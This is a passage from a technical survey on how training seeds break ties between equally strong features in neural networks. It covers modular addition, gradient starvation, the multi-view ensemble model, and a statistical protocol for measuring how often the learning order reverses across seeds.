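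At a plateau, the active coefficients minimize the error subject to limits on their signs. If two active features are duplicates, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, and infinitely many solutions fit equally well. General position, together with a property of the usual starting point, makes the active columns linearly independent, so each plateau has only one solution. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning* studies networks that start from pretrained weights, for which that property can fail. It also assumes that there are always fewer active coefficients than examples.

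Features of equal strength can satisfy general position. For example, two training examples could have one feature with values (1, 0), another with values (0, 1) and a target of (1, 1). Neither column is a copy or the negative of the other, and both are equally correlated with the target. In the algorithm of Pesme and Flammarion, as Kunin and colleagues describe it, a coefficient activates when its accumulated gradient reaches 1 or −1. The two totals here are identical, so both coefficients activate at the same moment and the error falls in a single drop. Their usual start never breaks the tie because it gives every coefficient the same two weights, √2·α and 0, where α is the starting scale.

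A random start breaks the tie at any finite scale α. As α shrinks, the delay between the tied features becomes negligible relative to the waiting time in a two-layer network, but not in a deeper one. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the result of Pesme and Flammarion to deep networks with generic starting directions, where the coefficients need not start alike. For special starting directions, earlier work showed that training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, a rule that treats all features alike. For generic directions, the 2026 paper proves that training minimizes a modified version of that sum. When several solutions fit the data, tied features can then end with different coefficients as well as emerge at different times.

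Proofs for fully connected linear networks exclude exact ties. Kunin and colleagues, like Min and Vidal, assume that all the singular values are distinct, because equal ones leave no single strongest mode to activate next.

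## Finding what the seed selects in modular addition

Researchers often train small networks on modular addition, a task with an exact tie between features. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p. For p = 7, the numbers 5 and 4 give 2. There are only p² possible inputs, so an experimenter can train on all of them.

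Networks that solve the task place the numbers on circles. The circle of frequency k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/p, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves (p − 1)/2 different frequencies when p is odd. The network's score for a candidate answer c is roughly a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), one for each frequency it uses, and every term peaks at the right answer. One frequency is enough in principle, but networks use several, and the seed influences which ones.

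### Why the frequencies are tied

Multiplying every number in the addition table by a fixed m from 1 to p − 1, modulo p, keeps every entry correct, because if a + b = c, then ma + mb = mc. When p is prime, no two numbers have the same product with m, so the multiplication only relabels the numbers and the full table maps to itself.

The relabelling permutes the frequencies, because a wave of frequency k, read at position mt instead of t, is a wave of frequency km. For p = 7 there are three frequencies, and multiplying by 3 turns 1 into 3, 3 into 2 (9 mod 7 is 2) and 2 into 1 (frequencies 6 and 1 give the same circle). For any prime p and any two frequencies, some multiplier turns the first into the second.

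Each number is usually given to the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 at the number's own position and 0 elsewhere. Relabelling the numbers then only shuffles the network's input and output weights. Gradient descent, Adam and weight decay (a constant pull of every weight towards zero) work the same way on shuffled weights, so the symmetry argument for exact ties applies if the input and output weights all start from the same distribution. Each frequency is then equally likely to be learned first, with a probability of 1 in 11 for p = 23 and 1 in 29 for p = 59.

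The symmetry constrains the rest of the order much less. Multiplying by m and by −m has the same effect on the frequencies, so for p = 23 there are only 11 different relabellings, compared with almost 40 million possible orders. Once frequency k comes first, the symmetry does not make 2k and 3k equally likely to come second.

If p is not prime, some multipliers give two numbers the same label, so fewer frequencies are tied. For p = 12, a relabelling can exchange frequencies 1 and 5, but none can turn frequency 1 into 2, 3, 4 or 6.

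### How a train-test split breaks the tie

Experimenters often train on part of the table and test on the rest. A random split breaks the tie, because multiplying by m moves some training pairs into the test set.

We can estimate the resulting gap from a neuron that squares its input and is already tuned to one frequency. Across the table, the standard deviation of its contribution to the right answer is about 2.06 times the mean. If p = 59 and the training set is a random 80% of the pairs, this variation shifts the strength of each frequency by about 1.7%, and two frequencies typically end up about 2.5% apart. With p = 31 and 60% of the pairs, each shift is about 5.4%.

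These gaps matter little when the network squares its inputs, because the leading term then has order 3. Between two frequencies with one random overlap each, a 2.5% gap changes the odds of coming first from 50:50 to about 51:49. If every run draws a new split, the odds are again exactly 50:50.

Holding out whole families of pairs would keep the tie exact. Multiplying a and b by each nonzero residue mod p turns any pair other than (0, 0) into a family of p − 1 pairs with the same ratio of a to b. For p = 59 there are 60 such families of 58 pairs each, and holding out 12 of them gives a 20% test set that every relabelling preserves.

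A symmetric split can have side effects, though. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, studied two other symmetries of the table, swapping a and b, and adding a number to a while subtracting it from b. Both leave the sum unchanged. They used kernel methods, which predict from similarities between examples, rather than neural networks.

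With p = 61, they trained on every pair except those of the form (a, a), a split that stays the same when a and b are swapped. One of their kernels got 0% of the held-out pairs right. After they moved a single random pair from the training set to the test set, the same kernel got 98% right. Anyone who builds a split from whole families should therefore choose families that swapping a and b does not map onto one another, and should check that the network still generalizes.

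### Which frequencies survive in a shared embedding

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked whether the starting weights predict which frequencies a network ends up using. Their network looks up each number in an embedding, a table of 59 trainable 128-entry vectors, and feeds the two vectors to a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained it on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps, using AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) and a strong weight decay of 0.5.

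A frequency's signal is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of the embedding at that frequency. All 29 frequencies begin with similar signals, but only three to five survive training, while the rest fall almost to zero. With 128 entries per vector and Gaussian starting values, we can calculate that the starting signals have a standard deviation of about 9% of their average, and that the largest of the 29 is typically about 18% above the average.

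To test whether these small differences matter, Ding and colleagues drew 10 embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new weights for the fully connected part and a new data split every time. A frequency's survival rate, the share of those 50 runs in which it survived, had a correlation of 0.85 with its starting signal. The new splits average out any advantage that a particular split gives to a frequency, so the differences in survival rate come from the embedding. But a frequency with a large starting signal still fails to survive in some runs, so the signal alone does not determine the outcome.

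How fast the signal changes during the first four steps also helps to predict survival. Weight decay shrinks every signal at first, and the frequencies that shrink least are more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used the starting signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the frequencies survived. If three to five of 29 survive, always predicting that a frequency won't survive is right 83% to 90% of the time.

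The interventions are stronger evidence, because in them Ding and colleagues changed the starting embedding and left the rest of the set-up alone.

| Starting embedding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One frequency far above the average signal | It survives in nearly every run |
| One frequency far below the average signal | It rarely survives |
| Two frequencies with signals s and r·s, all others at 10⁻⁶ | The stronger always survives, and the weaker survives more often as r rises. Frequencies that started near zero sometimes come back |
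| Only the frequency that ended strongest in an earlier full run | Other frequencies grow from zero, and the network ends with four |
| Only the two that ended strongest in the earlier run | The network solves the task with these two |
| One or two frequencies picked at random | The network struggles, and at least three frequencies survive |

Ding and colleagues do not explain why near-zero frequencies return. The two-layer linear network may partly explain it. In that network, a mode with no first-layer weight still has an initial overlap, which comes from its second-layer weights. Similarly, erasing a frequency from the embedding leaves the next layer's random weights in place, and these can pass a gradient back to the missing frequency. This would explain how a frequency can grow from zero, but not why it sometimes beats one that started with a large signal.

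The last two rows of the table are also hard to tell apart. The two frequencies from the earlier run may have succeeded because they suited that run's other weights, or because they are a good pair whatever the other weights are. Some pairs could be better than others, since relabelling makes two pairs equivalent only if the ratio between their frequencies is the same.

The choice of frequencies is close to random across seeds. Suppose every run keeps exactly four of the 29 frequencies. By symmetry, two independent runs then share 0.55 frequencies on average, so at least 45% of such pairs have none in common, even if both networks solve the task perfectly.

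### How frequencies compete within a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, got a different result with a network that has no embedding and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. They trained it on all 529 pairs for p = 23. Each neuron became tuned to a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

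One analysis of how a neuron settles on one frequency uses neurons that square their input and start from small weights. A neuron's input weights, as a function of the number t, are a sum of waves, and so are its output weights. At frequency k, the input wave has magnitude u and phase φ, and the output wave has magnitude w and phase ψ. Squaring the sum of the input waves for a and b produces several terms, one of which is a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The output wave matches that term only if ψ = 2φ. The misalignment is the distance of the angle D = 2φ − ψ from zero around the circle.

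While the weights are small, neither the other neurons nor the other frequencies in the same neuron affect these quantities, which follow

du/dt = 2p·u·w·cos D,

dw/dt = p·u²·cos D,

dD/dt = −p(4w + u²/w)·sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign before u²/w in the last line. Its own equations for the two phases, and its formula linking misalignment to growth, require a plus.)

If the misalignment starts below 90°, both magnitudes grow from the start. If it starts above 90°, they shrink until the phases have turned enough to bring it below 90°. Larger magnitudes make the phases turn faster, and better alignment makes the magnitudes grow faster.

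The frequency that starts with larger magnitudes and a smaller misalignment tends to win. He and colleagues prove a narrower version. If all frequencies in a neuron start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. (They define the misalignment as the larger of D and 2π − D, but the result makes sense only with the smaller.)

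With Gaussian starting weights, the magnitudes differ too. The equations can be solved to find how much misalignment a larger starting magnitude can offset. The table gives the time until a frequency's growth runs away, in units of 1/(p·m(0)), assuming that u and w both start at m(0).

| Starting misalignment | Time to runaway growth | Head start in magnitude that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.62 | none |
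| 45° | 0.65 | 1.04× |
| 90° | 0.75 | 1.21× |
| 135° | 1.03 | 1.65× |
| 170° | 1.88 | 3.0× |

A misalignment of up to 90° delays a wave only slightly. By comparison, the largest of 11 random starting magnitudes is typically about twice the median. Magnitude therefore mostly determines which wave wins, unless the largest wave starts badly out of phase. Scaling down all the initial weights lengthens every time in the table by the same factor and leaves the winner unchanged, as expected at order 3.

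The table doesn't apply directly to the ReLU network, because a ReLU neuron multiplies only two small weights, so its leading term has order 2, and its frequencies don't grow independently. He and colleagues show that a ReLU neuron that starts with frequency k also picks up small amounts at multiples of k, such as 3k and 5k, and that the push towards the r-th multiple falls as 1/r². This is one way k could influence which frequencies follow it. They also report that squaring neurons often train badly, because the few with well-aligned starting phases grow much faster and dominate the output.

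### Why one network keeps four frequencies and another keeps all

If each of the 512 neurons settles on one of 11 frequencies independently, each frequency gets about 47 neurons, and the chance that any frequency is missing is about 10⁻²⁰. The seed then has no influence on the set of frequencies, but it determines which neuron carries which frequency. A given neuron has the same frequency in two runs only 1 time in 11. With 50 neurons instead of 512, a run would miss at least one frequency about 9% of the time, so the set would begin to depend on the seed.

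Ding and colleagues' network keeps three to five of 29 frequencies, and its width can't explain why it keeps so few. If each of the 100 neurons in a hidden layer picked a frequency at random, about 28 would appear on average.

Weight decay explains part of the difference. Ding and colleagues found that without it, all the frequencies survive and the network fails to generalize. As they raised the weight decay, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell. Weight decay also removes frequencies in He and colleagues' network, at least when they train on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0. The network first memorizes the training pairs, with traces of several frequencies in each neuron, and weight decay then removes the weaker ones. This happens separately in each neuron, so a frequency removed from one can survive in another.

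The architecture probably explains much of the rest. In a network with an embedding, all the neurons receive the numbers through the same 59 vectors, so when weight decay removes a frequency from these vectors, every neuron loses it. Ding and colleagues also found that more frequencies survive as the vectors lengthen from 16 to 128 entries, and as p increases. In a one-hot network, each neuron has its own weights for every number, and no shared layer limits how many frequencies the network can hold.

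The benefit of extra frequencies also differs between the two studies. With 128 neurons at a fixed scale, He and colleagues calculated an error of 1.64 for one frequency, 0.60 for two, 0.029 for four and about 10⁻¹⁴ for all 11. When Ding and colleagues removed all but three circles, the error was already close to zero.

A third network falls between these two. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a one-hot network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons for p = 31, using a much weaker weight decay of 0.001.

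| | Ding and colleagues | Sager and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies available | 29 | 15 | 11 |
| Input | trained embedding | one-hot | one-hot |
| Hidden layers | two of 100 neurons | two of 256 neurons | one of 512 neurons |
| Share of pairs used for training | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Frequencies in use | 3 to 5 | 6.7 on average | all 11 |

The last row mixes three measures: frequencies that survive in the embedding, frequencies needed to recover 95% of the full test accuracy, and frequencies that dominate at least one neuron. The three networks also differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each difference. Training the network of He and colleagues with and without a shared embedding, at several levels of weight decay, would separate the two explanations.

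### What the learning rule changes

Sager and colleagues trained the same network with two kinds of learning signal, both passed through Adam. Backpropagation calculates the exact gradient for each weight. In deep feedback control, a controller pushes the network's output towards the target during training, and each layer learns from the resulting change in its activity. Averaged over three seeds, networks trained with backpropagation needed 6.7 input frequencies to recover 95% of their test accuracy, and networks trained with feedback control needed 9.3. Since the optimizer was the same in both cases, the difference comes from the learning signal.

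A gentler change has a similar effect. Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer so that every neuron's gradient had the same size but kept its direction. When they kept only the six strongest frequencies, test accuracy was 0.86 for the ordinary network and 0.69 for the one trained with rescaled gradients. With eight frequencies, the accuracies were 0.97 and 0.86, so the network trained with rescaled gradients spreads the task over more frequencies.

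It also uses nearly all its neurons, about 254 of 256, compared with 154. They also analyze a simplified linear model in which each unit normally grows in proportion to its size, so differences between the starting weights persist. With rescaling, all units grow by the same amount, and the starting differences fade. This suggests that rescaling could weaken the seed's influence on which neurons the network uses, although their experiments measure how many neurons it uses, not whether it uses the same ones across seeds.

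Their comparison of optimizers replaced Adam with eight others, and all the networks learned the same circle-based method. Networks trained with seven of the eight left many neurons nearly unused, but those trained with Nero, which rescales the gradient for each neuron separately, used almost all of them. These results don't show whether the choice of optimizer changes the number of frequencies.

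The seed has little effect on how many neurons the network uses, but it affects the details of the solution. When Sager and colleagues trained networks with the same rule and data split but different starting weights, the networks' output scores had a correlation of only 0.45.

### Breaking the tie on purpose

We can fix the learning order by changing how we encode the numbers as inputs. Kunin and colleagues start from a template, a list of p values, and represent the number a by the same list shifted a places around. One-hot encoding is the special case in which the template has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The Fourier coefficients of that template all have equal size, which leaves the frequencies tied, whereas a template with coefficients of different sizes breaks the tie.

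The paper's example uses p = 20 and a template made of three waves, with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. A network of 18 squaring neurons learned the waves from largest coefficient to smallest, both in the simulation of Alternating Gradient Flows and in gradient descent. For this template, the formulas predict that the error drops by 5, then 1.25, then 0.31.

The order is clear because a frequency's strength here is the cube of its coefficient. Halving the coefficient makes the predicted wait eight times longer if the neurons start with the same norm. At order 3, with a strength ratio of 8, a single neuron with one random overlap per frequency still has about an 8% chance of a reversal, but the chance is far smaller with 18 neurons.

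Kunin and colleagues also state that a neuron's utility, which measures how well it matches what the network still has to learn, has no local maximum except at the strongest frequency. This seems too strong. If a neuron tuned entirely to a weaker frequency takes on a small fraction x of the strongest, the weaker frequency's contribution falls by an amount proportional to x², while the strongest adds only an amount proportional to x³, so the utility goes down. Every frequency in the template is therefore a local maximum, and some neurons may align with a weaker one first. The learning order still holds because these neurons grow more slowly.

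A template also lets an experimenter set the gap directly. For a 5% gap in strength, the coefficients should differ by about 1.7%, for example 10 and 9.83. Reducing the difference to zero restores the tie, so the experimenter can use the same network to measure how the reversal rate changes between the 5% gap and the tie.

### Other groups

Modular addition is an example of group composition, which means combining two elements of a set by a fixed rule. Another example uses the group S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A group's irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. They are the basic ways to write the group's elements as matrices so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. According to Sager and colleagues, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained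 on group composition learn different representations, in different orders, from run to run.

This variation need not come from an exact tie. For addition modulo a prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. In S5, however, every relabelling that respects composition just renames the five objects, which turns each representation into an equivalent copy of itself, so relabelling doesn't imply that different representations are equally strong. But if the leading term has order 3, as it does for modular addition with squaring neurons, the random start can reverse even a large gap. An order that varies between seeds is therefore weak evidence of a tie.

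## Judging when the first feature learned shuts out its equal

In the linear networks of the earlier sections, a learning order that changes with the seed usually doesn't change the final network. Each mode accounts for its own part of the target, so the error for the second mode remains until the network learns that mode. Two runs that learn the modes in opposite orders therefore end with the same learned strengths.

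The outcome differs when either feature alone fits the data. Whichever feature comes first removes the error that would have taught the network the other one, and the seed then decides which feature the final network relies on. (Frequencies in modular addition also push one another out, but there weight decay does much of the work.)

### The shut-out in a two-feature example

Take a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and two features that both reveal the label. A feature has the value y in examples that contain it and 0 elsewhere. The network's output is f = a1x1 + a2x2, where a1 and a2 are the learned strengths and each feature has its own weights. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), is the usual choice for two labels. Its slope gives the remaining error,

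r = 1/(1 + e^(yf)),

which is the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label. Each example pushes up the strength of every feature it contains, by an amount proportional to r.

If all examples contain both features, their strengths a1 and a2 get gradients of the same size, 1/(1 + e^(a1+a2)), which starts at about 0.5. Once a1 alone has reached 4.6, the size is 0.01, so feature 2 gets a fiftieth of its original gradient even if the network has barely begun to learn it.

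How far feature 2 falls behind depends on the order of the leading term. With two weights per feature, the strengths keep their starting ratio, as tied features do in a two-layer linear network. The network therefore uses both features, in proportions set by the seed. For example, starting strengths of 0.0010 and 0.0015 become 1.84 and 2.76 by the time they sum to 4.6.

With three weights per feature, all of size m, the learned strength is m³. The push on each weight is r times the product of the other two, so

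dm/dt = m²r.

Dividing by m² shows that 1/m falls at the rate r for both features, so the difference 1/m2 − 1/m1 stays constant. Suppose the weights start at 0.0010 for feature 1 and 0.0009 for feature 2. The difference is then 111, so m2 can never exceed 1/111, or about 0.009. The learned strength of feature 2 stays below one millionth, so the 10% difference in starting weights determines which feature the final network learns.

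For features of unequal strength, the constant is 1/(s2m2) − 1/(s1m1), so the feature with the larger s·m(0) wins. The same score set the learning order at order 3, so when the features are redundant, the reversal rates estimated for order 3 are also the rates at which the network ends up with the weaker feature.

These derivations assume small initial weights. At standard scales, the neurons influence one another from the first step, and *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) describes how the growth of one component can then suppress another. The example also requires separate weights for each feature, because a fully connected linear network with one output would learn the sum of the two features as a single mode, and the seed would not determine which feature is learned first.

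### When the network still learns the other feature

Now let a share u of the examples contain only feature 2, and an equal share only feature 1. The push on feature 2 becomes

(1 − 2u)/(1 + e^(a1+a2)) + u/(1 + e^(a2)).

Learning feature 1 removes the first term. The second term stays near u/2 until feature 2 grows, because learning feature 1 doesn't help with those examples. The table continues the order-3 example, with the same starting weights of 0.0010 and 0.0009.

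| Examples with only feature 2 | Push on feature 2 at the start | Push after feature 1 is learned | Learning time of feature 1 | Extra wait for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.005 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 220,000 |
| none | 0.50 | 0 | 2,000 | never learned |

So the network learns feature 2 later if some examples need it, training lasts long enough, and nothing else removes the error on those examples first. The most likely thing to remove it is memorization, in which the network fits each remaining example using noise specific to that example.

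A linear model gives a rough condition for whether the leftover examples are fit mainly through feature 2 or through their own noise. If n leftover examples share feature 2, one gradient step improves the fit of each by an amount proportional to n + ‖ξ‖². The n comes from feature 2, scaled to length 1, and ‖ξ‖² is the squared length of the example's noise. Feature 2 therefore contributes more than half of the improvement only if n is larger than ‖ξ‖². With four leftover examples and a squared noise length of 10, it contributes 29%. In a higher-order network, its share also depends on how far behind it already is.

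An experimenter can also keep the error from disappearing. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) studies a classifier for tissue images that adds the outputs of two branches, one for the slide's composition and one for its spatial layout. In joint training, the gradient on the spatial branch decays. Training the composition branch first and then freezing its output restores that gradient. For networks that combine several types of input, *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) gives the weaker type its own loss, which keeps its gradient from decaying.

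### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. The first feature slows the learning of the second.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled through the training examples. In their demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points. When a thin gap let it tell the groups apart by horizontal position alone, it ignored the vertical position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam did not change this.

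Their theorem doesn't explain how the seed leads a network to favor one of two equally strong features. It treats the network as linear in its weights and adds weight decay, so there is one best solution, whatever the starting weights. When the two features are equally strong, the equations for them decouple and neither feature starves the other. In the two-feature example, the seed has a lasting influence because growth speeds up as the weights grow, which doesn't happen in a model linear in its weights.

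As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues penalize large outputs instead of large weights. They tested this on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, although they tuned the penalty with access to the test condition. Because colour gave the wrong answer for some training images, there was always some error left to teach the network the digit's shape. The penalty shouldn't help when features are fully redundant. In the two-feature example, the penalty depends only on the sum a1 + a2, so the gradients for both features vanish together once the sum settles.

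### The multi-view model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed a model of image data in which the first feature learned shuts out the other in almost every class. Each class has two features, or views, such as wheels and headlights for cars. A share 1 − μ of the images shows both views clearly, and the rest show only one, chosen at random. In their introductory example, 80% of images show both views, 10% only the first and 10% only the second, so μ is 0.2.

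The network has two layers, and its activation function behaves like a fourth power for small inputs and a straight line for large ones. The leading term therefore has order 4. Allen-Zhu and Li state that their result holds for any power from 3 upwards, which fits the two-feature example, where the shut-out appears at order 3 but not at order 2. Training then goes as follows:

1. Each class has several neurons, whose random starting weights overlap a little with both views. The view with the higher score, which combines strength and starting overlap, grows first.
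2. The network now classifies every image that contains this view correctly. In the introductory example that is 90% of the training set, and these images stop contributing to the gradient.
3. The images that show only the other view are too few to teach it, so the network memorizes them. Allen-Zhu and Li assume about k^1.2 single-view training images for k classes. For 100 classes, that would be two or three per class.

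Training accuracy reaches 100%, but the network gets about half of the single-view test images wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the test error lies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ for almost every seed. If the two views are balanced, the symmetry argument for ties implies that each is learned first in about half of the classes, and two networks trained from different seeds learn the same view first in only about half of the classes. Their accuracies are still almost identical, so comparing accuracies would not reveal that the seed changed which views they learned first.

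Averaging the outputs of several networks recovers the missing views. If one network that has learned the wheels is enough for the average to be right, the average fails on a wheels-only image only when every network learned the headlights instead. The error is then μ/4 for two networks and about 0.001μ for ten, and the proven bound for averages is 0.001μ. In self-distillation, one network trains further to match the outputs of another and ends up with the views of both. The proven bound for self-distillation is 0.26μ, close to the μ/4 for two averaged networks.

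Allen-Zhu and Li allow one view to appear with more weight throughout the data and note that the starting weights can still reverse the order in which the views are learned. If one view has 10% more weight, its strength at order 4 is 1.1⁴, or 1.46, times as large. The other view can offset this with a 21% larger starting overlap. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) describes a similar competition between types of input, in which joint training amplifies a small initial imbalance.

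### The image experiments of 2020

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of ResNet-34, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Only the seed differed between the copies.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network (average of ten) | 71.66% |
| Outputs of the ten networks averaged | 76.85% |
| Sum of ten networks, trained jointly | 68.88% |
| One network trained to match the average | 73.74% |
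| One network trained to match another single network | 73.14% |

The single networks' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, yet averaging the networks added 5.2 points. Training them jointly gave no such gain. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that jointly trained networks share one error, so a view that any of them learns can shut out its alternative in all ten.

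The theory fits the direction of these results better than their size. It predicts that averaging removes nearly all test errors, but averaging removed 18% of them in the experiment. It also predicts that a network trained to match the average gets the whole benefit, but ResNet-34 got 40% of it and the larger ResNet-28-10 got 72%.

In another test, they removed most of the channels in a middle layer of a trained network and trained new networks on what remained. In one configuration, keeping an eighth of the channels lowered single-network accuracy from 76.1% to 69.2%, but lowered the average's accuracy only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Different channels evidently carry overlapping information about the class. The test doesn't measure whether any two views are equally strong.

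They also ran a control on synthetic data with Gaussian inputs, which have no separate views. Averaging gave no consistent gain there, even though single networks varied more from seed to seed than on CIFAR-100.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) had already offered a more general account in *Deep Ensembles*, in which networks with different random starts reach different solutions and make different predictions, even without redundant features. A gain from averaging the networks' predictions fits both accounts, so it can't show that natural images have the multi-view structure.

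### Do natural data contain near-equal redundant features?

Much of the later work assumes the multi-view structure. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) does, and so does *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024), although the latter also presents its results as confirming that a class has several independent features.

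The evidence for redundancy is good. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) filtered the photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, into bands of coarse to fine detail and trained a network on each band alone. Every band gave more than 60% accuracy, even one in which people can't recognize the objects. But coarse detail usually predicted the class best, and networks trained on the full images relied mainly on it.

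Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on artificial images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. This ranking matched how easily each feature could be read from the untrained network. In the terms used here, the architecture gives colour a larger initial overlap, and a large enough advantage would decide the winner for nearly every seed. Hermann and Lampinen kept the starting weights fixed, so they didn't measure how often a seed reverses the preference.

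Other work suggests that a shut-out is rarely complete. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) looks for small groups of image regions, where each group alone is enough to preserve a trained network's prediction. In the images it shows, one network had three to six such groups, such as a cat's left and right eyes and ears. This supports the idea that a class has several views, but a single network had learned all of them.

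Recent comparisons between seeds are mixed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models that have similar accuracy but differ because of randomness in training. Two models that predicted the same class could still depend on different parts of the input, as the multi-view model suggests. This difference was weaker on image data, the setting Allen-Zhu and Li had in mind.

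When a network starts from a pretrained model, the seed may have little effect on which features it learns. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained small add-on matrices for a frozen pretrained network from 15 seeds to predict brain scans. The weight changes were almost unrelated between seeds, but the resulting changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.934, and averaging over seeds gained almost nothing. The pretrained network had probably already determined the useful features, and changing that network improved accuracy.

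In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested image networks on data unlike their training set. Groups of networks trained from different seeds did much better than one network with more weights. A group trained to have dissimilar internal representations did better still, so random seeds alone had left some useful features unlearned. On language models, none of his methods for increasing diversity beat random seeds alone.

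## Testing whether an order is stable across seeds

Most of the reversal rates so far come from simplified models. To find the rate for a particular network and data set, an experimenter has to train the network many times with different seeds and count the reversals.

### Setting up the runs

1. Choose a measure for each feature before looking at any run. In a linear network, this is the projection of the learned matrix onto the data's modes. In other networks, it could be accuracy on test examples that only this feature can solve. Fix the threshold too, by default half of the final value.
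2. Record the measures often enough. The time between two recordings should be much shorter than the expected delay between the two features.
3. Train one set of runs that differ only in their starting weights, another that differ only in the data sample, and another that differ only in batch order. Then train a set in which all three vary.
4. For each pair of features, count the share of runs in which the weaker one came first. This is the pairwise reversal rate.
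5. In each run, subtract the stronger feature's learning time from the weaker one's. Divide the mean of these differences by their standard deviation.

The subtraction in step 5 has to happen within each run because some runs are slow for every feature, and this shared delay would inflate the spread without affecting the order.

A set of runs tests whether an order is stable only against the randomness that varies between the runs. Sampling makes one of two near-equal features slightly stronger, so networks trained from sixty initializations on one data sample could all learn the features in an order that the next sample reverses. One unusual initialization could also reverse the order on every sample, so runs that vary the data sample should use several initializations.

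In some software, changing the batch seed changes more than the batch order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Their code shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so each seed produces sequences that no other run contains.

### How many runs are enough

If the true reversal rate is r, the chance of seeing no reversals in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. When no reversals are seen, the upper limit on r at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the rate at which that chance is 5%.

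| Runs | Upper limit after no reversals | Upper limit after one reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

Twenty runs can easily miss a moderate problem. If the true rate is 5%, 36% of such experiments show no reversal at all.

These limits apply to a single pair of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a limit that holds for all of them at once is looser. If no pair reverses, that limit is 29% after 20 runs and 11% after 60.

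Learning times carry more information than counts. If the differences from step 5 are normally distributed, a mean of 2 standard deviations corresponds to a reversal rate of 2.3%, and a mean of 3 standard deviations to 0.1%. Measuring a mean of 3 standard deviations in 20 runs puts the true rate below about 2%, whereas the count alone only puts it below 14%.

A normal distribution describes learning times poorly when growth is faster than exponential. At order 3, a few runs with a tiny starting overlap take extremely long and dominate the mean. Taking logarithms of the learning times fixes most of this, but the normal formula still underestimates rare reversals. For two features with a strength ratio of 100 and one Gaussian overlap each, it gives a reversal rate of 0.2%, while the exact rate is 0.6%.

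### Finding the cause by intervention

If reversals occur, the experimenter can change one thing at a time and see whether the order becomes stable.

| Cause of the reversals | Much smaller starting weights | Smaller steps or larger batches | New data sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, two-layer network | Stronger feature first more often | Little change | Little change |
| Starting weights, order 3 or above | Little change | Little change | Little change |
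| Minibatch noise | Small improvement at most | Stronger feature first more often | Little change |
| Finite data | Runs agree more, but on the sample's order | Little change | Order can change for most starts |

Shrinking the starting weights is the most informative test, because it helps the stronger feature in a two-layer network but not at order 3 or above.

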